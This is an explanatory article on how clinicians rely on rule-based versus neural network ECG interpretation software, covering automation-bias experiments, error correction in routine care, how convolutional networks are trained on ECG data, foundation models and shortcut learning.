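# How clinicians rely on neural network ECG models, compared with rule-based ECG software

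## Two kinds of ECG software and what each asks of the clinician

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and doctors use it to look for rhythm disturbances, heart attacks and other disorders. Computers have helped them read ECGs since the middle of the twentieth century. Most of this software is rule-based. It measures the waves on the tracing and applies criteria that experts have written, so a trained reader can check the result against the same tracing. Since about 2019, researchers have added neural network models, which are trained on large collections of labelled ECGs and report conditions that readers often cannot see on the tracing, such as a weak heart muscle. A clinician who receives such a report has to decide how far to rely on it, and it is unclear how much of the long experience with rule-based software still applies.

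### The tracing and its readers

Heart muscle contracts when an electrical wave passes through it. A standard ECG shows that wave from 12 directions, which doctors call leads. *Electrocardiography*, by Cascino and Shea, describes six leads that view the heart in a vertical plane and six in a horizontal one.

Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of marks on an ECG. The P wave is a small bump that appears when the atria, the heart's two upper chambers, activate. The QRS complex follows, a taller and sharper deflection from the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and body. The line then stays roughly level for a moment, in what is called the ST segment, before the T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. Readers judge the shape, height and timing of these marks against a fixed scale. According to StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians,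 one small square on the usual paper represents 0.04 seconds, and the standard recording lasts ten seconds.

The tracing shows how the electrical wave travelled but does not record movement, so a reader can only infer from it how well the muscle pumped. Cascino and Shea note that ultrasound and other imaging have replaced the ECG as the main test for some questions about the heart's structure, such as whether the wall of the left ventricle has thickened. The ECG remains critical for assessing rhythm and in the first minutes of a suspected heart attack.

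Technicians usually record the ECG and clinicians interpret it. In hospitals, a cardiologist often confirms the reading later. In an emergency department, the emergency physician acts on the first reading, and the cardiologist may reject it afterwards. General practitioners read ECGs too. *Interpretations of and management actions following electrocardiograms in symptomatic patients* (Wagenvoort, Willemsen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 300 ECGs that 14 Dutch general practitioners had recorded in daily practice.

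Many of the clinicians who check the software's readings make mistakes themselves. *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2020) pooled 78 studies of how well doctors and students interpret ECGs. According to the figures NEJM Journal Watch gives from the review, medical students were right 42% of the time, residents 56% and practising physicians 69%. Cardiologists and cardiology fellows reached only 75%. These figures probably understate everyday accuracy, because test sets often contain harder tracings than an ordinary clinic sees. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* cites earlier work in which up to 33% of interpretations contained a major error and up to 11% led to inappropriate care.

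### Two printouts

An ECG machine may print "atrial fibrillation" at the top of a tracing. In this rhythm the atria quiver instead of beating, and only some of their impulses reach the ventricles. Clinicians learn two signs of it: no distinct P waves, and QRS complexes at intervals that follow no pattern. A rule-based program works from measurements of the same kind. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) gives an example of a simpler rule. The program measures the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. If the interval exceeds 200 milliseconds, the program prints "first degree heart block", a diagnosis of slow conduction from atria to ventricles.

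The clinician can check either printout using only the tracing. If a clear P wave precedes every QRS complex and the beats are evenly spaced, "atrial fibrillation" is wrong. Clinicians have always been expected to check this kind of software's output. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* traces the advice to a 1976 comparison of several programs, which found that their overall accuracy was 80% and concluded that an experienced physician should review the results. By 2006, computers were interpreting more than 100 million ECGs a year.

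A neural network model might print "low ejection fraction likely". The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and doctors normally measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. The best-known model of this type, by Attia and colleagues, dates from 2019. They paired ECGs with echocardiograms from over 44,000 patients and trained a neural network, without writing rules for it, to identify those with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. They then tested it on more than 52,000 other patients. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* dates the first attempts to use neural networks on ECGs to the late 1980s and 1990s, but the size of the 2019 datasets and the focus on ejection fraction were new.

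A clinician who turns from this printout to the tracing cannot check the result by looking for a missing P wave or measuring an interval. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, write that the ECG carries information about the heart's structure that a human reader "cannot extract from the same tracing". This is a judgement from a literature review, which is weaker evidence than an experiment in which readers tried and failed to spot a low ejection fraction. It is probably also slightly overstated. Sau and Ng mention that a person might pick the duration of the QRS complex as a clue to a weak ventricle, and that networks use some features people recognise along with others that nobody had described. An experienced reader may therefore suspect a weak ventricle but has no sign on the tracing that would confirm it or rule it out.

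When the printout reads "Atrial fibrillation", the clinician needs to look at the tracing again, which takes perhaps a minute and can give a firm yes or no. With "Low ejection fraction likely", the clinician has to decide whether the patient should have an echocardiogram before knowing whether the model is right.

For clinicians, rule-based programs differ less from neural networks in transparency than one might expect. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia* describes the logic of rule-based programs as transparent and easy to audit. An engineer with the manual can audit it, but the doctor at the bedside usually sees only the conclusion. When Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about computer readings of ECGs, one of them already regarded the existing machines as "black box" systems because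 they give no account of how they reach a result. Clinicians have been protected from the errors of rule-based software mainly because they can see the finding on the ECG, whether or not they can see the rule.

### Three classes of output

Clinicians can check some findings from neural networks as well as those from rule-based programs. *From Automated ECG Interpretation to Multimodal Cardiovascular Intelligence* (Rech, 2026) describes networks that classify ordinary rhythm disorders about as well as cardiologists do. *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics* recounts a test in which a network correctly diagnosed 658 of 828 new ECGs (80%), while physicians with more than 12 years of experience averaged 621 (75%). When that network reports atrial fibrillation, a clinician can check the finding exactly as if a rule had produced it. For questions of reliance,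 sorting the outputs is therefore more useful than sorting the programs, and three classes are enough.

Visible findings, such as atrial fibrillation and first-degree heart block, are those that any trained reader can confirm or reject from the tracing. A careless or badly taught reader may still misjudge them.

Disputed patterns are subtle shapes on which experts disagree. Most involve the ST segment. A rise in this segment above the baseline can signal a heart attack, and emergency teams use fixed thresholds of elevation, the STEMI criteria (for ST-elevation myocardial infarction), to trigger urgent treatment. But Cascino and Shea list seven other causes of a raised ST segment, including inflammation of the sac around the heart, a high potassium level and a harmless variant called early repolarization. A heart attack can also produce changes too slight to meet the thresholds. One junior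 doctor told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues about looking hard at a tracing on which the machine had printed "STEMI" and not being able to find it. "I was terrified," the doctor said. Looking again helps in such a case, though it may leave the doctor just as unsure.

Disagreement among experts also weakens the evidence developers use to build and judge their software. In the perioperative review, 171 of 177 studies of AI for detecting poor blood supply to the heart muscle took cardiologists' readings of the ECG as the correct answer. Only four used coronary angiography, an X-ray that shows the arteries directly. Where cardiologists disagree with one another, a program's agreement with their readings is weak evidence that it can detect a blocked artery.

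Hidden conditions are those that no reader can reliably see on the tracing. The main example is low ejection fraction. Another is atrial fibrillation predicted from an ECG taken during normal rhythm, which one group trained a neural network to do using 494,042 ECGs from 142,310 patients. A report headed "atrial fibrillation" can therefore mean either that the tracing shows this rhythm or that the patient may have it at some other time, even though the tracing shows regular beats with a P wave before each. A clinician can't refute the second kind of report by pointing to the P waves.

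The class depends on the particular output and tracing, so the same disease can fall into different classes. A high potassium level sometimes produces tall, peaked T waves that a student could point to. But Shaulian and colleagues stress that these changes may be missing even when the level is dangerous, and a network that flags such a patient is reporting a hidden condition. A thickened left ventricle is hard to classify for a different reason. A common rule adds the amplitude of one wave in lead V1 or V2 to that of another in V5 or V6 and is met when the total exceeds 35 mm. Any reader can check the sum, but imaging is needed to show whether the wall is thick.

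Clinicians can now also give a general chatbot a photograph of an ECG. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Multimodal versions also accept images. The chatbot's answers can fall into any of the three classes.

### Measures of accuracy

When clinicians cannot confirm an output from the tracing, they rely on the model's past test results, which researchers report using three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, which was 86.3% in the 2019 test of the ejection fraction model. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, which was 85.7% in the same test. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

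A clinician who receives an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to have the condition, and PPV is the closest measure of that. Developers cannot give a single PPV that applies everywhere, because it falls as the condition becomes rarer among the people tested. Shaulian and colleagues point out that, for several diseases of the heart's valves and muscle, a model can separate the sick from the healthy very well in a study and still be wrong in a large share of its alerts in general practice.

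### Overreliance, underreliance and agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It shows up as overreliance, which means following wrong advice from the machine. Underreliance is the opposite error of rejecting or neglecting correct advice. The clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed had reason to worry about both. Several had learned early in their training to disregard the printed interpretation, and one called the current systems "wildly inaccurate". But interviewees also feared that better software would make doctors lazy and that they would lose the skill of reading ECGs themselves.

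How often clinicians agree with ECG software is a poor measure of overreliance on its own. Suppose a program answers one yes-or-no question about each of 100 tracings and gets 80 right. A clinician who accepts the 80 correct answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones agrees with the program 80 times and makes no mistakes. Another who accepts all 20 wrong answers and 60 of the correct ones also agrees 80 times, but makes 40 mistakes, 20 from overreliance and 20 from underreliance.

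Real data support the same conclusion. *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs on the accuracy of healthcare* reports that accuracy rose in every professional group when readers had the computer's interpretation, by 19.9% among medical students, 12.9% among primary care physicians and 10.9% among cardiologists in training. Some of those readers must have changed a wrong answer to a right one because of the computer's suggestion, so deference is not always a fault. The figures do not rule out overreliance, however, because an average gain can hide individual cases in which the computer misled a reader.

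Agreement therefore counts as overreliance only if the advice was wrong or the clinician had reason to doubt it and accepted it anyway. Both are true of a doctor who accepts "atrial fibrillation" without looking at a tracing that shows clear P waves. If the diagnosis happens to be right, a doctor who accepts it without looking at the tracing has been lucky, and a study that scores only final answers will miss the lapse.

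Both tests are harder to apply to hidden conditions. The tracing gives a clinician little direct reason to doubt the output, so any doubt has to rest on other evidence, such as a recent normal echocardiogram. Sometimes the tracing helps indirectly. Shaulian and colleagues describe a European evaluation in which an ejection fraction model did worse in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex, all of which a reader can see. It is also harder to judge whether the advice was wrong, because patients whom the 2019 model flagged despite a preserved ejection fraction were more likely than others to develop a weak ventricle later.

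A clinician who follows a low ejection fraction alert orders an echocardiogram, which shows whether the alert was right that day. If the clinician ignores the alert and doesn't order one, usually nobody finds out whether it was right. Researchers using routine records can therefore identify false alarms that clinicians followed much more easily than correct alerts they ignored, unless the researchers also arrange echocardiograms for the patients whose alerts were ignored.

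## What is known about reliance on rule-based software

Experts can confirm that a rule-based program has misread a rhythm by rereading the tracing. Researchers have therefore measured reliance on this software directly, by giving doctors incorrect printouts and by reviewing patient records. Four of their findings are specific enough to test on neural network models, but each depends on a condition that rule-based software usually meets and that a model predicting low ejection fraction may not.

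### A wrong printed diagnosis lowers readers' accuracy

Much of the evidence on false printouts comes from an experiment at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues gave 100 ECGs to 30 junior doctors, 15 training in cardiology and 15 in other fields such as oncology and gastroenterology. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnosis for each ECG. The doctors read every ECG three times at four-week intervals, once with no suggested diagnosis, once with a single suggestion and once with four to choose from, for a total of 9,000 readings. The researchers had removed the machines' own printouts and deliberately made half of the single suggestions wrong.

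The cardiology trainees and the other doctors both accepted almost nine in ten of the correct single suggestions. The trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong ones, and the other doctors accepted 42.3%. That gap fits the common belief that less expert readers rely more on the software, but with 15 doctors in each group it could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

*Automation bias in medicine* (2018), by Bond and colleagues, analyses what appear to be the same 9,000 readings and reports that a wrong printed diagnosis cut accuracy by 43.20% among the cardiology trainees and 58.95% among the others. These drops are percentage-point differences between readings with a correct printed diagnosis and readings with a wrong one, so they combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A conference abstract from the same year, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*,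 gives the underlying figures. The cardiology trainees were right in 84.86% of readings when the printed diagnosis was correct and 41.66% when it was wrong, compared with 86.38% and 27.43% for the others.

Isolating the harm from a wrong printout requires a comparison with doctors who had no printout. That difference is much smaller than the one between correct and wrong printouts. Novotny and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct reading between conditions. The baseline is evidently the wrong single suggestion, since it is the only condition without a ratio. Compared with that baseline, the odds of a correct reading were 10.87 times as high with a correct suggestion and 1.40 times as high with no suggestion. A wrong printout lowered these doctors' accuracy by roughly eight percentage points compared with reading alone.

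An older randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues points to a similar figure. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises its results. On tracings that the computer had misread, residents were right 57% of the time without the computer's reading and 48% with it. Correct computer readings raised their accuracy from 53% to 68%.

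In Brno, doctors rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and these ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (about 0.2). The correlation was weaker when the printed diagnosis was wrong. Cardiology trainees were more confident than the other doctors, even in readings that the assessors scored as dangerously incorrect.

This first finding depends on the reader being able to examine the same evidence as the program. Doctors in both groups rejected more than half of the wrong suggestions using only the tracing, because the researchers gave them no patient history.

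### Several suggested diagnoses mislead less than one

In the last round of the Brno experiment, the doctors chose among four suggested diagnoses, one of which was correct. They did worse than with a single correct suggestion but far better than with a single wrong one (odds ratio 4.43). Novotny and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first suggestion. With a list, readers have to go back to the tracing and compare the options instead of just confirming a single diagnosis. Novotny and colleagues suggest that ECG machines should print several diagnoses, which the vast majority of manufacturers did not do at the time.

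The experiment probably overstates the benefit of listing four suggestions. The round with the list always came last, so the doctors were seeing each tracing for the third time, though without feedback on their earlier answers. The list always included the correct answer, which no real program can guarantee, and a doctor choosing from it at random would have been right a quarter of the time. The order of the readings is also a problem in *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs on the accuracy of healthcare*, in which 892 participants read 30 ECGs without the computer's report and then the same 30 with it. Some of their 15.1% overall gain in accuracy may have come from practice.

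The value of a list also depends on how often the program is wrong. In Brno, half of the single suggestions were false, far more than clinicians would tolerate from a real machine. Readers were more accurate with a single correct suggestion than with a list, so they might make more correct readings overall if a program that is seldom wrong printed only one diagnosis, even though they would then accept more of its errors.

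Other ways of introducing doubt may have a similar effect. *SPICED ACS* examined a certainty index printed with the computer's diagnosis. Readers interpreted ECGs more accurately when the index was present, but they did worse when it was high and tended to do better when it was low. The researchers suggest that doubt made readers spend more time on the tracing, though they had not yet timed readers to test this.

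A list of alternative diagnoses helps only when the output is a familiar diagnosis and the reader knows how to tell it from the others. For example, a program might list three explanations for a fast, uneven pulse: atrial fibrillation, a normal rhythm with extra beats, and atrial flutter, in which the atria beat very fast but regularly and often leave a sawtooth line on the tracing. A doctor can choose among them by looking for P waves, extra beats and sawtooth waves.

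### Uncorrected errors reach treatment

Doctors in an experiment know that their mistakes will not harm a patient, but patient records show what happens when the software misreads an ECG in ordinary care. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reports on 382 patients whose ECGs the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. The ordering physician had not corrected the error in 92 of them (24%), and 39 (10%) had received inappropriate treatment, including drugs against blood clots. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (Bittencourt, 2025) appears to describe the same study but incorrectly puts the uncorrected share at more than two thirds.

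Primary care doctors corrected fewer errors. Lindow and colleagues collected every ECG that a program had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter at 31 Swedish health centres over six months, keeping one per patient. Experts reread all 988 and found 89 of the labels wrong. The records contained the primary care doctor's interpretation in 77 of these cases, and the doctor had accepted the error in 36 of them (47%). Twelve patients unnecessarily began anticoagulant treatment, which reduces clotting and raises the risk of bleeding. Their records showed no major bleeds.

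These results agree with an earlier test by Hillson and colleagues, which the Swedish paper also describes. Primary care physicians read ECGs in simulated cases, and two of the ECGs came with an incorrect computer reading of the rhythm. Only 24% of the physicians corrected one of these readings, and only 10% corrected the other.

Whether an error persists depends on whether a second reader checks the ECG. In nine of the Swedish cases, the primary care doctor asked a cardiologist to look at the ECG, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. That is a small sample, and the doctors who asked may already have had doubts. Five of the twelve patients who began unnecessary treatment later received the right diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. Lindow and colleagues propose that skilled readers at these services routinely recheck the ECG, since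 every Swedish patient who starts anticoagulants already goes to one.

### Physicians edit the output in routine care

Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the software's draft report with the final version for 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. The physicians who finalised the reports changed 31.3% of them.

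Physicians removed some statements much more often than others. They removed "anterior infarct", meaning damage from a heart attack in the front wall of the heart, from 44.6% of the reports in which the program had printed it, and "inferior infarct", the same damage in the lower wall, from 32.0%. The term they added most often was "prolonged QT interval", an abnormally long time between the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave, which can precede dangerous rhythms. The table shows the pattern for some of the broader categories that Chiu and colleagues used.

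| Type of statement | Removed when the program had printed it | Added when the program had not printed it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (sinus) rhythm | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| Abnormal rhythms | 28.3% | 1.13% |
| Conduction disorders | 24.5% | 0.32% |
| Poor blood supply or infarct | 39.4% | 0.13% |
| Pacemaker-related | 58.2% | 1.11% |

Physicians removed terms for poor blood supply and infarct 7,290 times and added them 869 times. They evidently thought the program reported these problems too often.

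These numbers show that physicians do not simply sign whatever the machine prints, but they do not measure overreliance. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as an edit and had no independent diagnosis to check the software's or the physician's version against. An unchanged report may have been correct, or the physician may have missed an error. The sample also excludes reports that no physician reviewed and physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports. Eight very busy readers account for half of the sample.

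The share of edited reports fell from 42.2% in 2011–2012 to 18.4% in 2023, although it rose in the middle of the period. Chiu and colleagues think that better versions of the software may explain the decline. But Bittencourt argues that a more accurate system can increase automation bias, because users who see it as reliable check it less. Either explanation would lead to fewer edits, so the data cannot show which is right. Edit rates by physician experience do not resolve this either. Physicians with under 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%.

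Readers can edit selectively in this way much more easily when they know the program's typical errors, which are well documented for rule-based software. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports mistakes in the interpretation of more than a third of 526 patients' tracings. It also reports that false findings of poor blood supply to the heart were associated with body mass index and with enlarged heart chambers that the program had missed. The Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* states that overdiagnosis is more common than missed diagnosis, but that missed diagnoses can do more harm. It describes a 71-year-old man with atrial fibrillation whose printout at a local health check showed a slow-conduction diagnosis instead. He was told to come back in a year.

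A reader who knows the errors rule-based software makes can often see how the program made them. Extra beats accounted for about half of the false reports of atrial fibrillation and flutter that Lindow and colleagues examined. In one tracing, the program misread the patient's movements as flutter waves. Lead I, which compares only the two arms, was clean, so the disturbance had to come from the left leg.

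### Which conditions a low ejection fraction prediction removes

The first finding depends on readers being able to see the abnormality on the tracing, and they cannot reliably see a low ejection fraction there. A cardiologist's skill at reading waveforms therefore gives little protection against a wrong output. The finding is also harder to test for low ejection fraction. In Brno, doctors were less accurate with a wrong printout than without one, but doctors judging ejection fraction from an ECG have little accuracy to lose. An experiment on a model that detects low ejection fraction would need a different outcome, such as whether the clinician orders an echocardiogram.

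Doctors know what low ejection fraction means and how to investigate it, but they are not used to diagnosing it from an ECG, and that unfamiliarity is what matters for the second finding. If a model listed low ejection fraction beside three other hidden conditions, the clinician could not choose among them by rereading the tracing, though the patient's symptoms and history might help.

A second reader of the ECG is no better able to check the prediction than the first, so a cardiologist's signature on the report does not confirm it as an echocardiogram would. A false report of atrial fibrillation can lead straight to a prescription, whereas a false alert for low ejection fraction should lead first to an echocardiogram that exposes the mistake. If the model misses a low ejection fraction, no alert prompts that examination.

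Clinicians can still learn some of the typical errors of a neural network model. Developers can identify the patients in whom a model does worse, as in the European evaluation of an ejection fraction model, and tell clinicians when to be more doubtful. However, that knowledge does not let a clinician find the mistake on the tracing. With rule-based software, a clinician can sometimes do this, for example by spotting the extra beat that led to a false report of atrial fibrillation.

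## How a neural network learns to find what readers cannot see

Experts could write rules for atrial fibrillation because they already knew what it looks like on a tracing, but they had only weak clues for a low ejection fraction. Developers of neural network models therefore collect thousands of ECGs with the right answer for each patient. A training procedure then adjusts the network until its output matches those answers as closely as possible. Through this training, the network can pick up signs that nobody has described, but it can also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with the heart.

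### From voltages to a score

An ECG machine stores a tracing as a long list of voltages, and the 2019 model for low ejection fraction works directly on that list. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) describes the input as a ten-second recording with 500 readings per second from each of 12 leads, which makes 60,000 numbers. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, used only eight leads for their heart attack models because the other four can be calculated from those eight with simple arithmetic.

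Some networks take a picture of the ECG instead, so the input is the brightness of each pixel. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) lists a model that used images from PDF files and detected an ejection fraction of 50% or less with a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 92.9%.

The first layers of the network consist of filters. A filter is a short row of numbers, or weights, that slides along the recording. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the voltage beneath it and adds up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 picks out upstrokes. The sum is zero on a flat stretch of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 millivolts, but 0.5 on a steep rise of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 millivolts. Engineers call this operation convolution, and a network of such filters a convolutional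 neural network.

Between layers, the 2019 model sets negative sums to zero and keeps only the largest value in each short stretch. Filters in later layers therefore cover longer parts of the heartbeat and can combine simple shapes into complicated ones. Six layers process each lead separately and another layer combines the leads, so the result can depend on a relation between two leads that no cardiologist would think to compare.

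The last layers condense all this into a score between 0 and 1, which the developers treat as the probability of a low ejection fraction. Scores above a set threshold are reported as positive. In the 2019 model the threshold is 0.256, so a patient who scores 0.25 gets a negative result and one who scores 0.26 gets a positive result. Lowering the threshold catches more people with the condition but also flags more people without it.

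### Training and the loss

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random, and training improves them by means of a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct answers. Nyström and colleagues used the common choice for yes-or-no questions, binary cross-entropy. For one patient it is:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, p is the model's score, and ln is the natural logarithm. Only one half of the formula matters for each patient, because the other half is multiplied by zero. For a patient with the condition, the loss is about 0.11 if the model scores 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1, so the loss for a confident mistake is about twenty times that for a confident correct answer.

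After each batch of ECGs, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average loss, then shifts the weight slightly in that direction, and it repeats this many times. The networks that Nyström and colleagues compared had between about 20,000 and 33 million adjustable parameters, most of them weights, and a network of that size can fit accidental details of its training examples. When trained only on ECGs from patients with chest pain, the largest network did this and gave the worst results. Researchers therefore test a model on patients whose ECGs were not used in training. Nyström and colleagues kept all of a patient's recordings in the same group, so that a network could not score better by recognising a patient from its training data.

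### Labels from another test

The formula contains only a label and a score, with no terms for P waves or ST segments, so what the network learns depends on where the labels come from. If cardiologists label the tracings, the network learns to reproduce their readings, including the mistakes they share. The 2019 model's labels came from echocardiograms, so it could learn to use any ECG feature that tends to accompany a weak ventricle, including features no cardiologist had noticed.

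Developers can take labels from many other sources, such as angiograms for models that detect a blocked coronary artery. Nyström and colleagues used a later diagnosis. Their label was positive if the Swedish national patient register recorded a heart attack within 30 days of the patient's arrival at an emergency department with chest pain, as it did for just under 6% of visits. They also trained networks on age and sex, which every hospital has on file but few clinicians would try to read from an ECG. From the ECG alone, their larger networks estimated age with an average error of less than seven years and identified sex correctly in 88–90% of cases.

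Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*, describe such signals as "largely unrecognizable to human interpreters". Three of the four reviewers, Noseworthy, Attia and Friedman, had worked on the 2019 study. The word "largely" is important, because familiar ECG findings also carry some of the information about a weak ventricle. Before neural networks, researchers had built scores from these findings. One of them, which the 2021 validation paper describes, counted six ECG findings in 10,782 patients. A score above 3 had a specificity of 94.7% but a sensitivity of only 44.3%. The network's sensitivity of 86.3% came from a different group of patients and at a lower specificity, so comparing the two sensitivities does not show how much of the network's performance comes from signs that readers don't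 know.

Echocardiography is also less exact than the formula implies. A patient with an ejection fraction of 35% is labeled 1 and a patient with 36% is labeled 0, although many measurements are uncertain by more than that difference. In the Russian study that supplied the 2021 validation data, two standard ways of calculating ejection fraction agreed poorly (an R-squared of 0.3, where 1 would be perfect).

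### The 2019 model and its false positives

*Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), the original study by Attia, Kapa and colleagues, used records from the Mayo Clinic in the United States for both training and testing. Each patient had an echocardiogram within 14 days of the ECG, according to the German review *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*.

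The area under the curve (AUC, sometimes written AUROC) in the test was 0.93. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking.

The model's AUC of 0.93 is high, but about two-thirds of its alerts were wrong by the study's definition of a low ejection fraction, 35% or less. About 7.8% of the patients had a low ejection fraction, so a group of 1,000 would include 78 with the condition. The model would flag 67 of them and about 132 of the 922 without it.

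The researchers then followed patients whose first echocardiogram had shown no weakness. Those with a positive ECG result later developed a low ejection fraction at about four times the rate of those with a negative one (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, suggested in Medical Xpress' *Study uses AI to create inexpensive* (2019) that the model had presumably identified very early changes that precede heart muscle weakness.

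That explanation is plausible, but the hazard ratio does not prove it. High blood pressure or an old heart attack can alter an ECG and also make later heart failure more likely, so the model may have detected the risk factor rather than the beginning of the weakness. Even a fourfold risk may also be small. However, Shaulian and colleagues describe a similar result that gives the explanation some support. Some patients whom a model had wrongly flagged for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, later developed significant narrowing.

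The finding makes a normal echocardiogram after an alert harder for clinicians to interpret, because an alert that was wrong about the patient's current condition may still have been informative about their future one. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) notes that trials still have to establish how to manage such patients, including when to repeat the scan. A clinician who dismisses the alert as a mistake may be relying on the model too little, but no study yet shows what follow-up schedule would reflect the right amount of reliance.

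### Foundation models

The Mayo Clinic could train its model because it had tens of thousands of patients with both an ECG and an echocardiogram. Most hospitals have far more ECGs than matching echocardiograms. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 tries to use those unmatched ECGs through pre-training, in which a network first learns a general task from a very large collection and then the medical task from a smaller one.

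Nyström and colleagues pre-trained networks to predict age and sex from about 837,000 ECGs, then trained them to predict heart attacks in patients with chest pain. None of the 837,000 ECGs came from those patients. With pre-training, the AUC of the best network rose from 0.79 to 0.85. Pre-trained networks needed only about 2,500 ECGs from patients with chest pain to match networks trained on the full set of 25,000 without pre-training.

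A foundation model applies the same idea on a larger scale and serves as the starting point for many tasks. The first stage of training often needs no labels. HeartBEiT, an early example, learned by filling in hidden parts of ECG images. Bollmann and colleagues review several newer models. ECGFounder learned from more than 10 million ECGs labelled with 150 categories. Moody and colleagues pre-trained a network on 800,035 unlabelled ECGs and then adapted it to detect an ejection fraction below 35%. On outside data, its AUC was 0.949, compared with 0.894 for the same kind of network without pre-training.

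The gain from self-supervised pre-training, which needs no labels, was much smaller when developers had plenty of labelled data. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues compared two models that detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The AUC was 0.926 with pre-training and 0.917 with ordinary supervised training. The gap widened as the researchers reduced the amount of training data, so pre-training probably helps most at hospitals that want to adapt a model but have few echocardiograms of their own.

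Models have also begun to cover more conditions at once. EchoNext predicts whether a patient has any structural heart disease, and also predicts specific components such as valve disease and a low ejection fraction. Its developers used more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients at eight hospitals. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports an AUC of 0.852 for the model on internal data.

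The clinician still receives a score or an alert about something that is not visible on the tracing. Bollmann and colleagues found no prospective study that had tested a foundation model against echocardiograms in screening for low ejection fraction. Researchers also know little about how much the prediction changes when the same patient has a second ECG.

### Shortcuts

A network learns to use whatever features lower its training loss. If most of the training examples of atrial fibrillation share a certain heart rate, the network may learn the rate instead of the rhythm. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* uses this example to illustrate shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Chen and colleagues list recording devices, signal filtering and local hospital practice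 among the possible sources of such shortcuts. For example, if a cardiac ward uses a different ECG machine from a general clinic, traces of the machine in the signal would help predict who is ill.

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, looked for shortcuts by destroying the shape of the ECG. They first trained a network on a public collection of 21,837 ECGs to recognise conduction disorders and thickened heart muscle, and it reached an AUC of 0.90. They then shuffled the voltages within each lead, which left no P waves or QRS complexes to read, and a new network trained on these recordings reached 0.88. On ECGs from a different source, the first network's AUC fell to 0.70.

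Ong Ly and colleagues take the 0.88 as a measure of how much the network could gain from shortcuts. That probably overstates the problem for ECGs, because scrambling changes the order of the voltages but not their size, and unusually large voltages are a recognised sign of a thickened ventricle. The researchers' correction formula also predicted an AUC of 0.52 on the outside data, well below the observed 0.70, though that dataset had only 157 patients. The experiment still shows that a network can score almost as well on data from the same source as its training data without using the shape of any wave.

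Differences between ECG machines do not always give a model a shortcut. Nyström and colleagues tried to predict heart attacks from the machine's location, software version and identification number, and did no better than chance (AUC 0.495). This suggests that those variables offered no shortcut in their Swedish data, though it does not rule out others.

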